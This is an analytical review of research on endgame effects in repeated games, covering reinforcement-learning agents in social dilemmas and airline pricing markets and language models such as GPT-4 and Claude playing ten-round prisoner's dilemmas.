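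Researchers use games with no last round because they want to know whether independent learners can discover reciprocity. In a game with a fixed number of rounds, constant defection is the only equilibrium for selfish players, so if the learners defected, it would be unclear whether they had failed to discover reciprocity or had correctly discovered that it would not benefit them. But cooperation in a game with no last round does not show whether the learners would still cooperate if there were one.

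Even without a last round, selfish learners often fail to cooperate with each other. Jiralerspong and Gidel (2023), in *AI4GCC*, trained a learner on an infinite-horizon prisoner's dilemma in which it saw only the outcome of the previous round. Against tit-for-tat, it learned to cooperate regardless of that outcome. When it played against itself, it quickly settled on constant defection, although equilibria with higher payoffs existed. An experimenter therefore cannot attribute mutual defection to an approaching end without first showing that the same learners cooperate when the end is far away or absent.

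### Games played from pictures

DeepMind researchers moved the study of social dilemmas from tables of payoffs to small simulated worlds. Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, trained pairs of Q-learners on two games with episodes of exactly 1,000 steps. In one of them, Gathering, players earn a point for each apple they collect, and apples grow back after a delay. Players can also fire a beam at each other, and a player hit twice is removed from the game for a while. Leibo and colleagues measured aggression by how often a player fired, and found that it increased when apples were scarce or when hit players stayed away for longer.

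The players saw a 16-by-21-pixel colour picture of their surroundings, with no step counter. Their networks had two layers of 32 units and no memory of earlier pictures, so they could not count steps themselves. Pardo and colleagues point out that observations sometimes contain accidental clues to the time, such as the distance a robot has travelled. Such clues are less likely in Gathering because apples keep disappearing and growing back.

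Even a player that knows exactly how much time is left might not become more aggressive at the end of Gathering. Removing a rival gives no direct reward and helps only by letting the player collect extra apples while the rival is away. The final step leaves no time to collect any, so a time-aware agent would have less reason to attack as the end approached, the reverse of what happens in the prisoner's dilemma. In the other game, Wolfpack, two players hunt a moving prey, and both earn a reward if they are near it when one of them catches it. Because that reward arrives immediately, a player who helps with the hunt does not depend on anyone returning the favour later.

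Discounting also limits the influence of an episode's end when it is many steps away. Leibo and colleagues used a discount factor of 0.99 per step, so a reward 100 steps away counts for 37 percent of its full value and one 300 steps away for 5 percent. For most of a 1,000-step episode, the end would hardly affect such a learner's choices even if the learner could see a clock.

*Melting Pot 2.0* (Agapiou, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2022) uses more than 50 such games to test how well trained programs deal with unfamiliar partners. The programs again see only pictures, but their networks include a long short-term memory (LSTM), which carries information from one step to the next and can in principle learn to count. However, Agapiou and colleagues trained it on sequences of 100 steps, so a reward at the end of a long episode gave it no direct training signal about what to remember from much earlier.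 It could more easily learn to time short events than to count 2,000 steps.

The games differ in how they end, and also in whether a player would gain anything by knowing when they end.

| Game | When an episode ends | What a player could gain by knowing |
|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma for two players | After at least 1,000 steps, with a 10% chance of stopping after each further 100 | Little, because the game usually continues |
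| Coins, in which players can take coins that belong to a partner | After at least 300 steps, at random | Little, for the same reason |
| Allelopathic Harvest, in which players replant berries to make them ripen faster | After 2,000 steps | It could stop replanting once new berries have no time to ripen |
| Boat Race, in which pairs row across a river | After eight races of 300 steps | Little, because rowing properly with a cooperative partner already pays best |

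The prisoner's dilemma in this collection uses the same payoffs as Ann and Bob's game. Players gather tokens for cooperation or defection before they meet, and trained players usually meet more than 50 times in an episode. Even a player that could count perfectly and knew the episode might stop after step 1,100 would expect a 90 percent chance of continuing. That is well above the 50 percent threshold at which the harshest punishment can make cooperation worthwhile.

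A program with memory could plausibly keep track of when Boat Race ends, since it needs to count only eight races. But a player who stops rowing properly slows its own boat as well as hurting its partner, so it has no reason to cheat in the last race. In Allelopathic Harvest, the end does matter, because replanting brings rewards only when the berries ripen. Even a group that shared all its rewards should stop replanting shortly before step 2,000. A fall in replanting near the end would therefore look like an endgame effect without showing that the players had been cooperating for fear of retaliation.

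In some games, the learners that Agapiou and colleagues tested also cooperated too little for the end of the game to make much difference. None learned to cooperate in Coins. Versions trained with shared rewards were among the best performers in the prisoner's dilemma, but a learner rewarded for its partner's points may have a reason to cooperate in the last round too.

### A visible step number and a random end

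One experiment, in Baker's *Emergent Reciprocity and Team Formation from Randomized Uncertain Social Preferences* (2020), did give its players a clock. Baker trained neural networks that included an LSTM on a prisoner's dilemma that had a 0.1 probability of ending after each step. Players earned 2 points each if both cooperated and 0 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector earned 4 and the cooperator lost 2. The players saw both players' previous moves and the current step number, but not the length of the episode. Because the probability of ending was constant, the step number did not help them predict the end.

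Baker's selfish learners ended up defecting constantly, even though cooperation should have been attractive in this game. Suppose a player is choosing between constant defection and Grim, and thinks the partner might use either. With these payoffs, Grim is the better choice if there is at least a 1 in 9 chance that the partner uses it.

The early stages of training probably explain this. Two untrained programs choose more or less at random, so neither one's next move depends yet on the other's last move. Defecting then earns 2 more points than cooperating, whatever the other program does. Both programs can learn to defect before either has learned to reward cooperation, and after that neither has a partner that rewards cooperation.

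As a remedy, Baker randomly varied how much each player's reward depended on the other players' points during training. At the start of each episode, the software divided the players into random groups. Each player's reward was a weighted average of its own points and those of the others in its group, with random weights. A player's own points might have a weight of 60 percent in one episode and 30 percent in the next. With two players, about half the episodes placed them in separate groups, so each was rewarded only for its own points.

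Let w be the weight Ann places on Bob's points, and 1 − w the weight she places on her own. If Bob cooperates, she gets 2 by cooperating and 4(1 − w) − 2w, or 4 − 6w, by defecting. If he defects, she gets 6w − 2 by cooperating and 0 by defecting. In both cases, cooperating is at least as good as defecting when w is at least one third. A player with a weight that high has no reason to defect in the last round, even if it knows the round is the last. Under Baker's method of drawing weights, a player has such a weight in three quarters of the episodes in which the two share a group.

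The players did not know the weights exactly. Each received a version blurred by a different amount, along with a number indicating that amount. Ann might therefore be unsure whether Bob gained from her success, and his moves would help her find out. The setup resembles the second model of Kreps and colleagues, in which each player suspects that the other might prefer mutual cooperation. Baker cites their work as a precedent.

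After training, Baker returned the players to the original game, without shared rewards or blurring. They cooperated with copies of themselves and defected more often against a program that always defected than against one that always cooperated. He repeated each experiment ten times. Players who had trained with more uncertainty generally learned to cooperate sooner. In one comparison, he classed a policy as reciprocal if it defected at least one more time against the constant defector than against the constant cooperator, a fairly lenient threshold for a ten-step test.

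Baker also varied the uncertainty to find out which part of it mattered. When both players received the same noisy information, they ended up always defecting. When each player received a different noisy version but the amount of noise was the same, they learned to cooperate, but many kept cooperating with a partner who always defected. Strong reciprocity emerged when the amount of noise also differed between players. It was more stable when each player had a 10 percent chance of being replaced during training by an earlier version of itself.

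Although training episodes ended at random, every test episode lasted exactly ten steps. The players had no way to know this, because nothing in their input changed for the test, and in training a game that reached step 10 would probably continue. Since the end was hidden, cooperation in the tenth step would not show that a player would cooperate if it knew the step was the last. Baker also reports the number of defections per episode, which is the same whether a player defects once in step 1 or once in step 10.

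A related test with three players examined a choice in the last step. In each step, two players chosen at random met while the third watched, and training episodes lasted 20 steps on average. Baker replaced one player with a program that either always cooperated or always defected, and kept the player he was studying out of the game until the final step, when it first met this program. Players trained with uncertain preferences defected much more often against the constant defector than against the constant cooperator, so they had evidently used what they had seen the program do to others. A selfish player that knew it was in the last step would have defected against both. These players did not know the step was the last, so their cooperation with the cooperator suggests that they were acting on a general rule about reputation.

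Baker's setup could test for an endgame effect if training episodes also lasted exactly ten steps, because the step number that the players already received would then identify the last step. A purely selfish player would gain 2 points by defecting in step 10 whatever its partner did, and training should eventually teach it to do so. How far defection would spread to earlier steps is harder to predict, because the players would also have trained with partners who had good reason to cooperate to the end. An experimenter could measure the effect of the visible end by training the same networks with and without the fixed length and counting defections at each step. *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models* (2025) similarly compares games with a fixed number of rounds, which both players know from the start, to games with an arbitrary number.

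### Cooperation until the last step

Baker states that a learner trained against tit-for-tat will cooperate until the last step of a game of fixed length, and indefinitely in an infinite one. He cites a 1996 article by Tuomas Sandholm and Robert Crites, *Multiagent reinforcement learning in the iterated prisoner's dilemma*. Baker's own prisoner's dilemma experiments used random endings in training, so they do not test the claim about games of fixed length.

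The statement also follows from the theory of single-agent learning, as long as the learner can identify the last step. Tit-for-tat is a finite automaton, a machine with a limited number of internal states. It has two, one for cooperating next and one for defecting next. According to *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026), learning against a fixed opponent of this kind is an ordinary single-agent problem, which standard methods can solve. In a ten-round game, the learner needs to distinguish only 20 situations, one for each combination of round and opponent state. The solution is to defect only in round 10.

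Facing tit-for-tat in this way is very similar to the Last Moment problem. Because the opponent never changes its strategy, its retaliation is part of the environment for the learner, like the penalty for being trapped in state B. This no longer holds if the opponent is also learning.

### Fixed horizons in a climate simulation

Jiralerspong and Gidel ran their experiment as part of an outside critique of AI for Global Climate Cooperation, a competition in which contestants proposed rules for climate negotiations. The organisers judged the proposals with a simulation in which reinforcement learners acted for countries. Jiralerspong and Gidel warned that episodes of fixed length could undermine cooperation by backward induction, and suggested drawing the length at random, for instance by giving each episode a constant chance of stopping at each step. They presented this as a precaution and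 did not report that the simulated countries had stopped cooperating near the end.

If the countries did reduce their efforts near the end, lack of retaliation would be only one possible cause. In each period, a country divides its output between consumption, investment and measures to limit climate change, and only consumption contributes directly to its reward. In the last period, a country gains nothing from investing or reducing emissions, because the benefits would come after the period ends. It would have the same incentive to consume everything if it were the only country in the world.

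Jiralerspong and Gidel found that training pushed countries towards consumption. In simulations without negotiation, total capital fell from 33,662 before training to 13,441 after 10,000 episodes, while total reward rose from about 105 to 165. They attribute this to the reward, which counts only consumption. A fixed end could add to the effect, since capital left over at the end is worth nothing to the learner. One test would be to train the countries on their combined reward, so that none could gain by cheating another. If they still cut back on climate measures just before the end, the cause would be that those measures had too little time to pay off.

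Jiralerspong and Gidel also propose a test of whether a trained group is vulnerable to defection. The experimenter freezes the trained agents, replaces one with a new agent trained against the rest, and checks whether the new agent earns substantially more than the one it replaced. If the new agent also received the remaining time as an input, the same test could measure how much a player could gain by defecting late. If the frozen partners cooperated to the end only because they had no clock, a new agent with one would learn to exploit them in the last step.

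## Pricing agents in markets with a closing date, 2024 to 2026

Trained programs are most likely to show an endgame effect when their partner also learns, the last step is fixed and they can tell how much time is left. *Learning Collusion in Episodic, Inventory-Constrained Markets* (Friedrich, Pásztor and Ramponi, 2024) combines all three conditions in a simulated airline market. Two deep reinforcement learners set prices for seats on flights that leave on the same day. They sell for 20 steps, after which any unsold seats are worthless.

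Both sellers earn more if they keep their prices high than if they compete. Economists call it tacit collusion when sellers keep prices high without an agreement. Here, keeping the price high counts as cooperation, although customers pay more, and undercutting the other seller counts as defection.

### A price war as a prisoner's dilemma

Each seller starts an episode with 8,800 seats, or 440 per step, and pays a cost of 1 for every seat it sells. In each step, both sellers see the latest prices and choose new ones at the same time. If the prices are p₁ and p₂, seller 1 attracts this share of 1,000 potential customers:

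exp((2 − p₁)/0.25) / [exp((2 − p₁)/0.25) + exp((2 − p₂)/0.25) + 1]

The 1 in the denominator represents customers who buy from neither seller, so a lower price attracts some of them as well as some of the rival's customers.

Friedrich and colleagues use two reference prices. At the competitive price, 1.693, neither seller could earn more by changing only its own prices. At the joint-profit price, 1.925, the sellers' combined profit is highest. Each seller picks from 15 prices that run from slightly below the competitive price to slightly above the joint-profit price.

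The demand formula gives these approximate profits for a single step, with seller 1's profit first:

| | Seller 2 charges 1.925 | Seller 2 charges 1.693 |
|---|---|---|
| **Seller 1 charges 1.925** | 337, 337 | 216, 410 |
| **Seller 1 charges 1.693** | 410, 216 | 302, 302 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma. A seller earns an extra 73 by undercutting a rival who charges 1.925, and each later step at competitive prices earns it 35 less than a step at high prices. A seller that undercuts in step 18 and then faces competitive prices in steps 19 and 20 still earns slightly more than one that never undercuts, but it would earn even more by waiting until step 20. Backward induction leads to competitive prices in all 20 steps.

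The limited stock of seats also affects these incentives. Without it, competition would push the price down to 1.471, and each airline would need about 9,400 seats for the whole episode, more than the 8,800 it has. Airlines that charge 1.925 throughout each sell only about 7,300, so near the end they have seats to spare and the stock limit no longer discourages undercutting. Spare seats could therefore explain part of a late fall in prices. However, a single owner of both airlines would not cut prices to fill them, because 1.925 is the most profitable price even in the last step.

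### The collusion index

To compare pairs of sellers, Friedrich and colleagues calculate how far each seller's profit has moved from the competitive level towards the joint-profit level:

(profit − competitive profit) / (joint-profit level − competitive profit)

They average this over the 20 steps to get one number for each seller, Δ₁ and Δ₂, and combine the two:

collusion index = ((√Δ₁ + √Δ₂) / 2)²

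The index is 0 if both sellers earn competitive profits and 1 if both earn the joint-profit level. The square roots lower the index for unequal pairs. Two sellers who each score 0.1 have an index of 0.1, but if one scores 0 and the other 0.2, the index is 0.05.

This average can easily hide an endgame effect. A pair that earns the full joint profit for 17 steps and competes in the last three scores 0.85, and so does a pair that competes in the first three steps and colludes afterwards. Telling the two apart requires the prices at each step.

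### Learning to compete, then to collude

Friedrich and colleagues trained 100 pairs of sellers with each of two algorithms. One was a deep Q-network (DQN), the neural-network version of a Q-learner, which learns from random samples of its stored past steps. It normally picks the price with the highest estimated value, but it chooses every price at random at first and 1.5 percent of prices at random by the end of training. The DQN sellers trained for 50,000 episodes.

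The other algorithm was PPO, which Pardo and colleagues used for their simulated robots. A PPO network assigns each price a probability, then draws a price at random according to those probabilities. Training raises the probability of prices that earned more than expected, but limits how much the probabilities change in each update. The PPO sellers trained for only 1,000 episodes.

With both algorithms, the sellers first learned to compete, because a rival that prices almost at random does not reward high prices. Baker's selfish learners never got past this phase, but here the two sellers' prices rose gradually together as random choices became rarer, then levelled off. Over the last tenth of training, the average collusion index was 0.43 for PPO and 0.23 for DQN.

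The two sellers in a pair stayed together throughout training, while Selten and Stoecker's students kept changing opponents. A seller that undercuts in step 20 can therefore lose profit in future episodes, because its rival may learn to charge less. But the seller's estimates count only profit within the current episode, so it can't take this loss into account. It also carries nothing from earlier episodes into a new one except the changes training has made to its network.

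### Late undercutting by DQN but not PPO

After training, Friedrich and colleagues watched each pair of sellers play one episode. The DQN sellers raised their prices together over the first part and kept them above the competitive level until shortly before the end, when they undercut each other. The PPO sellers started with high prices and undercut each other gradually, without a sudden late drop, but their prices were still above the competitive level at the end.

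Friedrich and colleagues' explanation is that DQN learned that nobody can punish a late undercut, but was unlikely to discover the whole chain of backward induction through random trial and error. This is plausible because, by the end of training, a DQN seller tried any particular price at random in a given step about once in a thousand episodes. If undercutting in step 16 had become profitable, the seller would have had few chances to find out.

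Unravelling might also have continued more slowly beyond the 50,000 episodes. However, Friedrich and colleagues report that collusion among DQN sellers with limited stock settled at a stable level even when they extended the training. This evidence is indirect because the index averages the whole episode, and the small amount of random choice late in training would also slow any further change.

The PPO sellers' behaviour in the last step is harder to explain as a strategy, because undercutting there earns more whatever the rival does. They may have had too little practice, since they trained for a thousand episodes, or 20,000 steps, while the DQN sellers trained for a million steps. They also had little to gain from learning to undercut. A seller that charges 1.925 throughout earns about 6,700 in an episode, and undercutting in the last step would add about 1 percent. The comparison therefore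 does not show that either algorithm is inherently more likely to produce an endgame effect. Training PPO for as many steps as DQN would be a fairer test.

The gradual decline in PPO's prices is also ambiguous. It could be a mild endgame effect or part of a price cycle unrelated to the deadline. Such cycles sometimes occur in markets with no closing date, where sellers undercut each other little by little until one returns to a high price and the other follows. *Collusion of Reinforcement Learning-based Pricing Algorithms in Episodic Markets*, a workshop paper from the same team, reports these cycles among PPO sellers with unlimited stock in episodes of only five steps. A 20-step episode might contain one long downward stretch of a cycle.

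Competition throughout an episode is not clear evidence of unravelling either. When Friedrich and colleagues trained PPO on many episodes in parallel, the sellers quickly learned to compete and never began to collude, probably because the variety of episodes in each batch made it hard to learn how the rival responded. These pairs had no cooperation to unravel, although their final prices look much like what backward induction predicts.

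### Retaliation before the end

If the threat of retaliation kept the DQN sellers' prices high, an early undercut should reduce the profit of the seller that makes it. Friedrich and colleagues tested this by forcing one trained seller to cut its price in step 1 or step 9. The rival reacted only slightly, and the seller that had undercut soon returned to nearly its earlier price. Its profit over the whole episode was roughly unchanged, while the rival's fell by about 0.2 percent.

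A punishment that leaves the offender no worse off is only just strong enough to discourage undercutting. Friedrich and colleagues nevertheless conclude that the sellers sustained collusion through reward and punishment, citing the prices the networks would choose in a wide range of situations. In the middle of an episode, a DQN seller would slightly undercut a rival that had cut its price, and after its own cut would return to the previous price or higher. Near the end, it would respond more aggressively to a rival's cut and follow its own cuts with even lower prices.

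A stronger response near the end is more consistent with a seller taking profit while it can than with punishment as a deterrent, since the rival has little time left to change its behaviour. The forced price cuts all came by step 9, so they do not show how much a seller would have lost by undercutting later, such as in step 15.

Friedrich and colleagues also trained DQN sellers without a stock limit. These sellers charged high prices from the start of the episode instead of building up to them, and reacted more strongly to forced price cuts. They still undercut near the end, so spare seats cannot be the only cause. This version is closer to the ordinary repeated prisoner's dilemma, where time is the only limit.

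### Hiding the clock

If the sellers undercut late because they know the time, hiding it should change when they undercut. Friedrich and colleagues describe a separate test in which the sellers could not observe the time step. The sellers evidently could observe it in the other runs, although the formal model lists only the latest prices and the remaining stock as their input. Without the time step, the collusion index fell from 0.43 to 0.36 for PPO and from 0.23 to 0.19 for DQN. Friedrich and colleagues considered the effect small and saw no significant difference in behaviour.

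The plot for this test follows two DQN sellers over training, not from step to step within an episode, so it does not show whether the late undercutting disappeared. The index is also inconclusive. If hiding the time had only stopped sellers from undercutting at the end, the index should have risen, because both earn less once they start a price war. It fell instead, but the missing input might have made collusion harder to learn in the rest of the episode, which could have outweighed an improvement at the end.

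Even if late undercutting did continue, the sellers' remaining seats could have indicated that the end was near. A seller that has always charged the competitive price has 4,400 seats left after ten steps and 440 after 19. One that has always charged the joint-profit price has about 5,150 after ten steps and about 1,870 after 19. The market involves no chance, and a trained DQN seller always makes the same choice in the same situation. Each step of a pair's usual episode therefore has its own stock level, which can indicate the step.

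In another test, Friedrich and colleagues hid the rival's stock, which lowered the index by only 0.02 for each algorithm. The seller could still see its own stock and the time. A better test would hide the time from sellers with unlimited stock, but prices could still reveal it. If a pair raises its prices a little at every step, the latest price shows roughly how many steps have passed.

A random end would avoid these problems, because sellers could not infer the last step from stock or prices. Given the profits in the table and a rival that answers any undercut with competitive prices forever, high prices can be worthwhile if the probability of continuing is at least 0.68. The experimenter could train one group of sellers with a continuation probability of 0.95, which gives an average of 20 steps, and another with exactly 20 steps. Giving both groups unlimited stock would keep them comparable.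 If only the second group undercut around step 20, the known end would be the likely cause.

### Longer episodes

Friedrich and colleagues varied the episode length, training 40 pairs of agents in each condition, and found that both algorithms colluded more in longer episodes. They attribute this to the greater opportunity to punish undercutting. Embrey and colleagues found something similar in people, who cooperated more in longer games because they had more time to benefit from cooperating.

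Averaging over the whole episode explains at least part of the increase in the index. Suppose a pair earns the full joint profit in every step except the last three, when it competes. Its index is 0.70 in a ten-step episode, 0.85 in a 20-step episode and about 0.93 in a 40-step episode, although its behavior relative to the end is the same. To test whether longer episodes make sellers more cooperative, an experimenter would need to compare prices at the same distance from the end, or at least leave out the final steps.

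Longer episodes also gave DQN more situations to learn about, and the two sellers' prices matched less reliably. PPO did not have this difficulty. In the workshop paper's five-step episodes, PPO sellers with limited stock learned to compete. This is consistent with the effect of episode length, but those sellers also had a tighter stock limit, 420 seats per step, and different training settings. In the later study, both algorithms competed more when sellers had fewer seats, so the stock limit also matters on its own.

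### Sellers with no last step

It is unclear whether anyone has repeated the closing-date experiment. Two studies from 2026 examine deep reinforcement learners in similar markets with no last step, so they cannot confirm the late undercutting. They do provide evidence on whether trained sellers keep prices high because of what would happen after a price cut.

Banerjee (2026) trained DQN sellers with the same demand formula and unlimited stock in *Interpreting and Countering Collusion in Deep-Learning Pricing Algorithms*. They charged an average of 1.646, about 38 percent of the way from the competitive price to the joint-profit price. A trained seller lowered its price when a rival lowered its own for five periods, and raised it when the rival did. The sellers also received a summary of up to eight periods of past prices, so comparing them with Friedrich and colleagues' sellers would not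 isolate the effect of the closing date.

Banerjee then added an order book to reduce a seller's losses from retaliation after it undercuts its rival. The order book collected customers' promises to buy at a discount and gave their business for a limited time to a seller that cut its price far enough. That seller kept some guaranteed sales even if its rival retaliated. The sellers could not observe the order book, but they trained from scratch with it in place. Their average price fell from 11.75 percent to 6.23 percent above the competitive level.

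To find out why, Banerjee started trained sellers from identical high prices and forced one to undercut. Undercutting lost money overall without the order book but made money with it, mainly because later retaliation cost the seller less. This is good evidence that future losses helped keep these sellers' prices high. A closing date removes these losses only in the last steps, so a seller also has to learn when it is safe to undercut.

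Other high prices depend less on retaliation. In *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing*, Frick (2026) used soft actor-critic, an algorithm that can choose any price in a range, not just prices from a list. Some pairs learned to collude within 50,000 periods, compared with around a million for simple Q-learners. In 36 percent of simulations, the sellers had learned punishments that made a one-period undercut unprofitable. In the rest, a seller could usually gain by undercutting, but only by hundredths of a percent.

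*Learning to Charge More* (2025) distinguishes genuine collusion, which depends on reward and punishment, from spurious collusion, in which the programs have failed to discover a profitable undercut. Spurious colluders might keep their prices high in the last step because they have not discovered a profitable undercut there either. PPO's high final prices could be an example. Genuine colluders have learned how their rival responds to price cuts, but they too need enough experience of the last step to learn that no response will follow.

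*Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence* (2026), an audit of punishment among Q-learning sellers, matches trained sellers from separate training runs and switches learning off. This can help separate a general strategy from one that works only with a familiar rival. The same test would be useful in markets with a closing date. If DQN sellers still undercut in the last few steps against an unfamiliar rival that keeps its price high, they are probably responding to the time or their remaining stock. If they undercut from the beginning, their earlier cooperation depended on the partner they trained with.

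## First tests of language models in repeated games, 2023 to 2025

Friedrich and colleagues' DQN sellers needed tens of thousands of episodes of practice before they learned to undercut each other near the closing date, but a language model can play a prisoner's dilemma without any such practice. Between 2023 and 2025, several research groups had language models play repeated games. Most were interested in cooperation in general, so readers often have to infer last-round behaviour from totals and averages.

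### How a language model plays

Akata, Schulz and colleagues (2023), in *Playing repeated games with Large Language Models*, had pairs of models play many two-player games for ten rounds each. They described the payoffs as rules in plain English and called the two options F and J to avoid loaded words. They asked each model separately for its choice, then added both choices and scores to the prompt before the next round.

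A model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, do not change during such a game. The model can still react to its partner through in-context learning, because the prompt lists the earlier rounds. But it plays round 10, the last round, only once, and no later prompt contains the result, so any endgame effect must come from its earlier training and the prompt.

Besides the number of rounds, the goal the experimenter sets in the prompt may affect a model's choices, and so may the chance to write out some reasoning first.

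Experimenters can also adjust the temperature, a setting that controls how random the model's replies are. At zero, the model gives its most likely reply almost every time, so playing the same game a hundred times provides little more evidence than playing it once.

### GPT-4 after a single defection

Akata and colleagues told the models that they would play ten rounds with the same player and stated the current round in each prompt, so the last round was identifiable. In their prisoner's dilemma, each player earned 8 points if both cooperated and 5 if both defected. A player who defected against a cooperator earned 10, and the cooperator earned nothing.

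*Playing repeated games with large language models* appeared as a preprint in 2023 and in *Nature Human Behaviour* in 2025. The preprint covered GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The final version covered GPT-4, Claude 2, Llama 2 70B and two older OpenAI models, text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003. The models also played against three simple programs. One always cooperated, one always defected, and one defected in round 1 and cooperated from then on.

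GPT-4 cooperated with this last program in round 1, then defected in the remaining nine rounds, although the program cooperated in all nine. Akata and colleagues describe GPT-4 as unforgiving, and point out that theory predicts constant defection by selfish players who know the number of rounds. But GPT-4 had been defecting since round 2, so its defection in round 10 is not an endgame effect.

The games against partners who never defected are more useful. This table converts the published defection rates into numbers of rounds.

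| GPT-4's partner | Rounds in which GPT-4 defected | GPT-4's score |
|---|---|---|
| Program that always cooperates | 0 | 80 |
| Llama 2 70B | 0 | 80 |
| text-davinci-002 | 0 | 80 |
| Another copy of GPT-4 | 0 | 80 |
| Claude 2 | 7 | 43 |
| text-davinci-003 | 8 | 83 |
| Program that defects only in round 1 | 9 | 90 |
| Program that always defects | 9 | 45 |

These are totals for whole games, but they show that GPT-4 cooperated in every round, including the tenth, with all four partners who never defected. Defecting only in round 10 would have earned it 82 points instead of 80. GPT-4 had enough information to identify the last round but showed no endgame effect. This does not fit well with Akata and colleagues' description of GPT-4 as selfish, because a selfish player who understood the game would have taken the 2 extra points. However, they set the temperature to zero in the preprint, so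 each row may represent little more than one game.

GPT-4 had to answer with a single token, the small unit of text a model produces at each step, so it could not write out any reasoning about the end of the game. Its prompt for round 10 also listed nine rounds of mutual cooperation, and since GPT-4 was trained to predict text, it may have continued the pattern.

In another version, Akata and colleagues told GPT-4 that its partner would defect once but otherwise cooperate. GPT-4 then defected in every round. This could mean that it would exploit a partner when the prompt made clear that the partner would not retaliate. Retaliation was also impossible in round 10 of the original game, but GPT-4 had to infer this from the round number. However, the instruction also warned GPT-4 that its partner would defect, so it may have been responding to that warning instead. When the researchers told GPT-4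 that the other player sometimes made mistakes, it started cooperating again in round 3.

GPT-4 also refused to forgive under other wordings. For the final version of their paper, Akata and colleagues changed the order and names of the options, added cover stories, ran longer games, and replaced points with dollars or coins. In the variations on names and currency, joint cooperation exceeded 10 percent in only two cases, both using coins. GPT-4's opponent in those tests was the program that defects once, so they do not show whether a different wording would have led GPT-4 to defect in the last round against a partner that always cooperated.

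### Reasons for cooperating in the last round

In *GPT in Game Theory Experiments*, Guo (2023) had gpt-4-1106-preview, a November 2023 version of GPT-4, play five-round games against a copy of itself. Every prompt included the number of rounds left, which made the end harder to miss, and the model had to explain its reasoning briefly before choosing. Mutual cooperation paid each player $200 and mutual defection paid each $100. If only one player defected, the defector received $300 and the cooperator nothing.

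Guo instructed the model to pretend to be a human who cared about maximising payoffs and thinking strategically. He told some players to care about fairness as well, and others to care about selfishness. Each of the three possible pairings played 100 games at a temperature of 1, which allows the replies to vary. The players did not know whether their partner was fair or selfish.

Pairs of fair players cooperated in 99.4 percent of their 1,000 choices, defecting only about 6 times. Even if all of those defections came in round 5, the pairs still cooperated in 97 percent of their last-round choices. Experienced human players in Embrey and colleagues' experiment cooperated in the last round about 3 or 4 percent of the time.

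When at least one player was selfish, the overall cooperation rate was below 20 percent. Fair players almost never cooperated right after a partner exploited them, so cooperation had mostly stopped by the second round, and defection in the last round of these games is therefore not an endgame effect.

In the first four rounds, more than 95 percent of the explanations for cooperating mentioned encouraging the partner to cooperate later. Fewer than 20 percent showed concern for the partner's payoff. If future cooperation had been the only motive, the fair players should have stopped cooperating in round 5. To find out why they continued, Guo examined the explanations for all 207 cooperative choices in the last round and looked for three errors:

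- expecting one's own defection to make the other player defect in the same round, although both choose at the same time
- treating mutual defection as a risk that cooperation could avoid
- expecting retaliation after the last round.

About 80 percent of the explanations contained at least one of these errors, but Guo does not report how many wrongly predicted retaliation. In one printed explanation, the model wrote that there were no future rounds, nobody could retaliate, and defecting would pay the most. It still cooperated, partly because the other player might foresee the betrayal and defect too. This is a poor reason to cooperate, because a player facing a defector earns nothing by cooperating and 100 dollars by defecting.

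An error in a player's explanation did not necessarily cause its choice. Guo had told these players to care about fairness, which can be a good reason to cooperate in the last round even without any misunderstanding. He also used GPT-4 to classify the explanations and checked only a sample by hand.

The first error is also more reasonable than it looks. Both players were copies of one model with the same instructions, and their choices matched in nearly 99 percent of rounds. If one player defected, the other might well have defected too, even though neither could influence the other. But the prompts did not mention that the partner was a copy, and none of the explanations printed in Guo's paper relies on this.

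Guo's second experiment shows that the model could use the countdown. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split 100 dollars, and if the other rejects the offer, neither gets anything. Rejecting a low offer costs money now but may lead to better offers later, so it makes less sense as the end approaches. Over five rounds, rejections peaked at 72 in round 3, and every explanation for them mentioned the hope of better offers. Round 5 had only one rejection.

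There were only two rejections in round 1, so the low number in round 5 is weak evidence on its own. The players' explanations are stronger evidence. Among players who accepted offers of 30 dollars or less, about 80 percent mentioned in the last two rounds that few rounds remained, compared with fewer than 10 percent in the first two. The model is therefore unlikely to have cooperated in the last round of the prisoner's dilemma simply because it failed to notice that the game was ending. The ultimatum game may have been easier because a player who has seen the last offer only has to choose between some money and none.

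### Announcing or withholding the number of rounds

Akata and colleagues and Guo announced the length of every game, so they could not measure the effect of announcing it. In *FAIRGAME*, Buscemi, Proverbio and colleagues (2025) ran ten-round games, some with a known end and some with a hidden end. In February 2025, they tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 3.1 405B, Mistral Large and an OpenAI model that they list as GPT-4 but call GPT-4o when discussing the results. The models played in five languages, with three sets of payoffs and with cooperative or selfish personalities.

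Players in these games lost points instead of gaining them. In the standard version, each player lost 2 points if both cooperated and 6 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector lost nothing and the cooperator lost 10. A pair that cooperated more would therefore lose fewer points in total.

Buscemi and colleagues give contradictory accounts of how announcing the number of rounds affected penalties. They first write that penalties in English were generally lower when the number was unknown, particularly for GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Later in the same discussion, they write that an unknown number of rounds led to higher penalties in all settings, and that the same two models had significantly lower penalties when they knew the number, especially in English.

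Their charts do not show whether the models chose differently in round 10 when they knew it was the last. One compares total penalties over whole games under two conditions, which the caption describes as knowing or not knowing the opponent's personality. But the experimenters withheld the opponent's personality in every game, so the chart probably compares games with known and unknown numbers of rounds. A second chart shows the models' choices in each round, but it averages those two kinds of games together.

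Even with the right labels, total penalties could hide an endgame effect, as Friedrich and colleagues' collusion index can. In the standard version, two players who cooperate for nine rounds and both defect in the tenth lose 24 points each, compared with 20 for always cooperating and 60 for always defecting. Announcing the end could lead other pairs to cooperate more in earlier rounds. The average penalty could then be lower with a known end, even if every cooperative pair defected in the last round. To detect the effect, an experimenter would need to compare the models' choices in round 10 with and without a known end, as Buscemi and colleagues could do with their existing data.

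The combined averages show no general fall in cooperation over the ten rounds. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B tended to cooperate more as the game went on. The OpenAI model defected more over time with two sets of payoffs and less with the third. These averages include games in which the models did not know when the game would end, so cooperation may still have fallen late in the games whose length they knew.

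Buscemi and colleagues also tested how much the models relied on textbook knowledge. They turned the game into a story about plane-crash survivors deciding whether to hunt together, and described the consequences in words instead of numbers. Cooperation stayed high, but the models correctly identified the story as a prisoner's dilemma when asked. The test therefore does not show how a model would play without knowing the standard advice.

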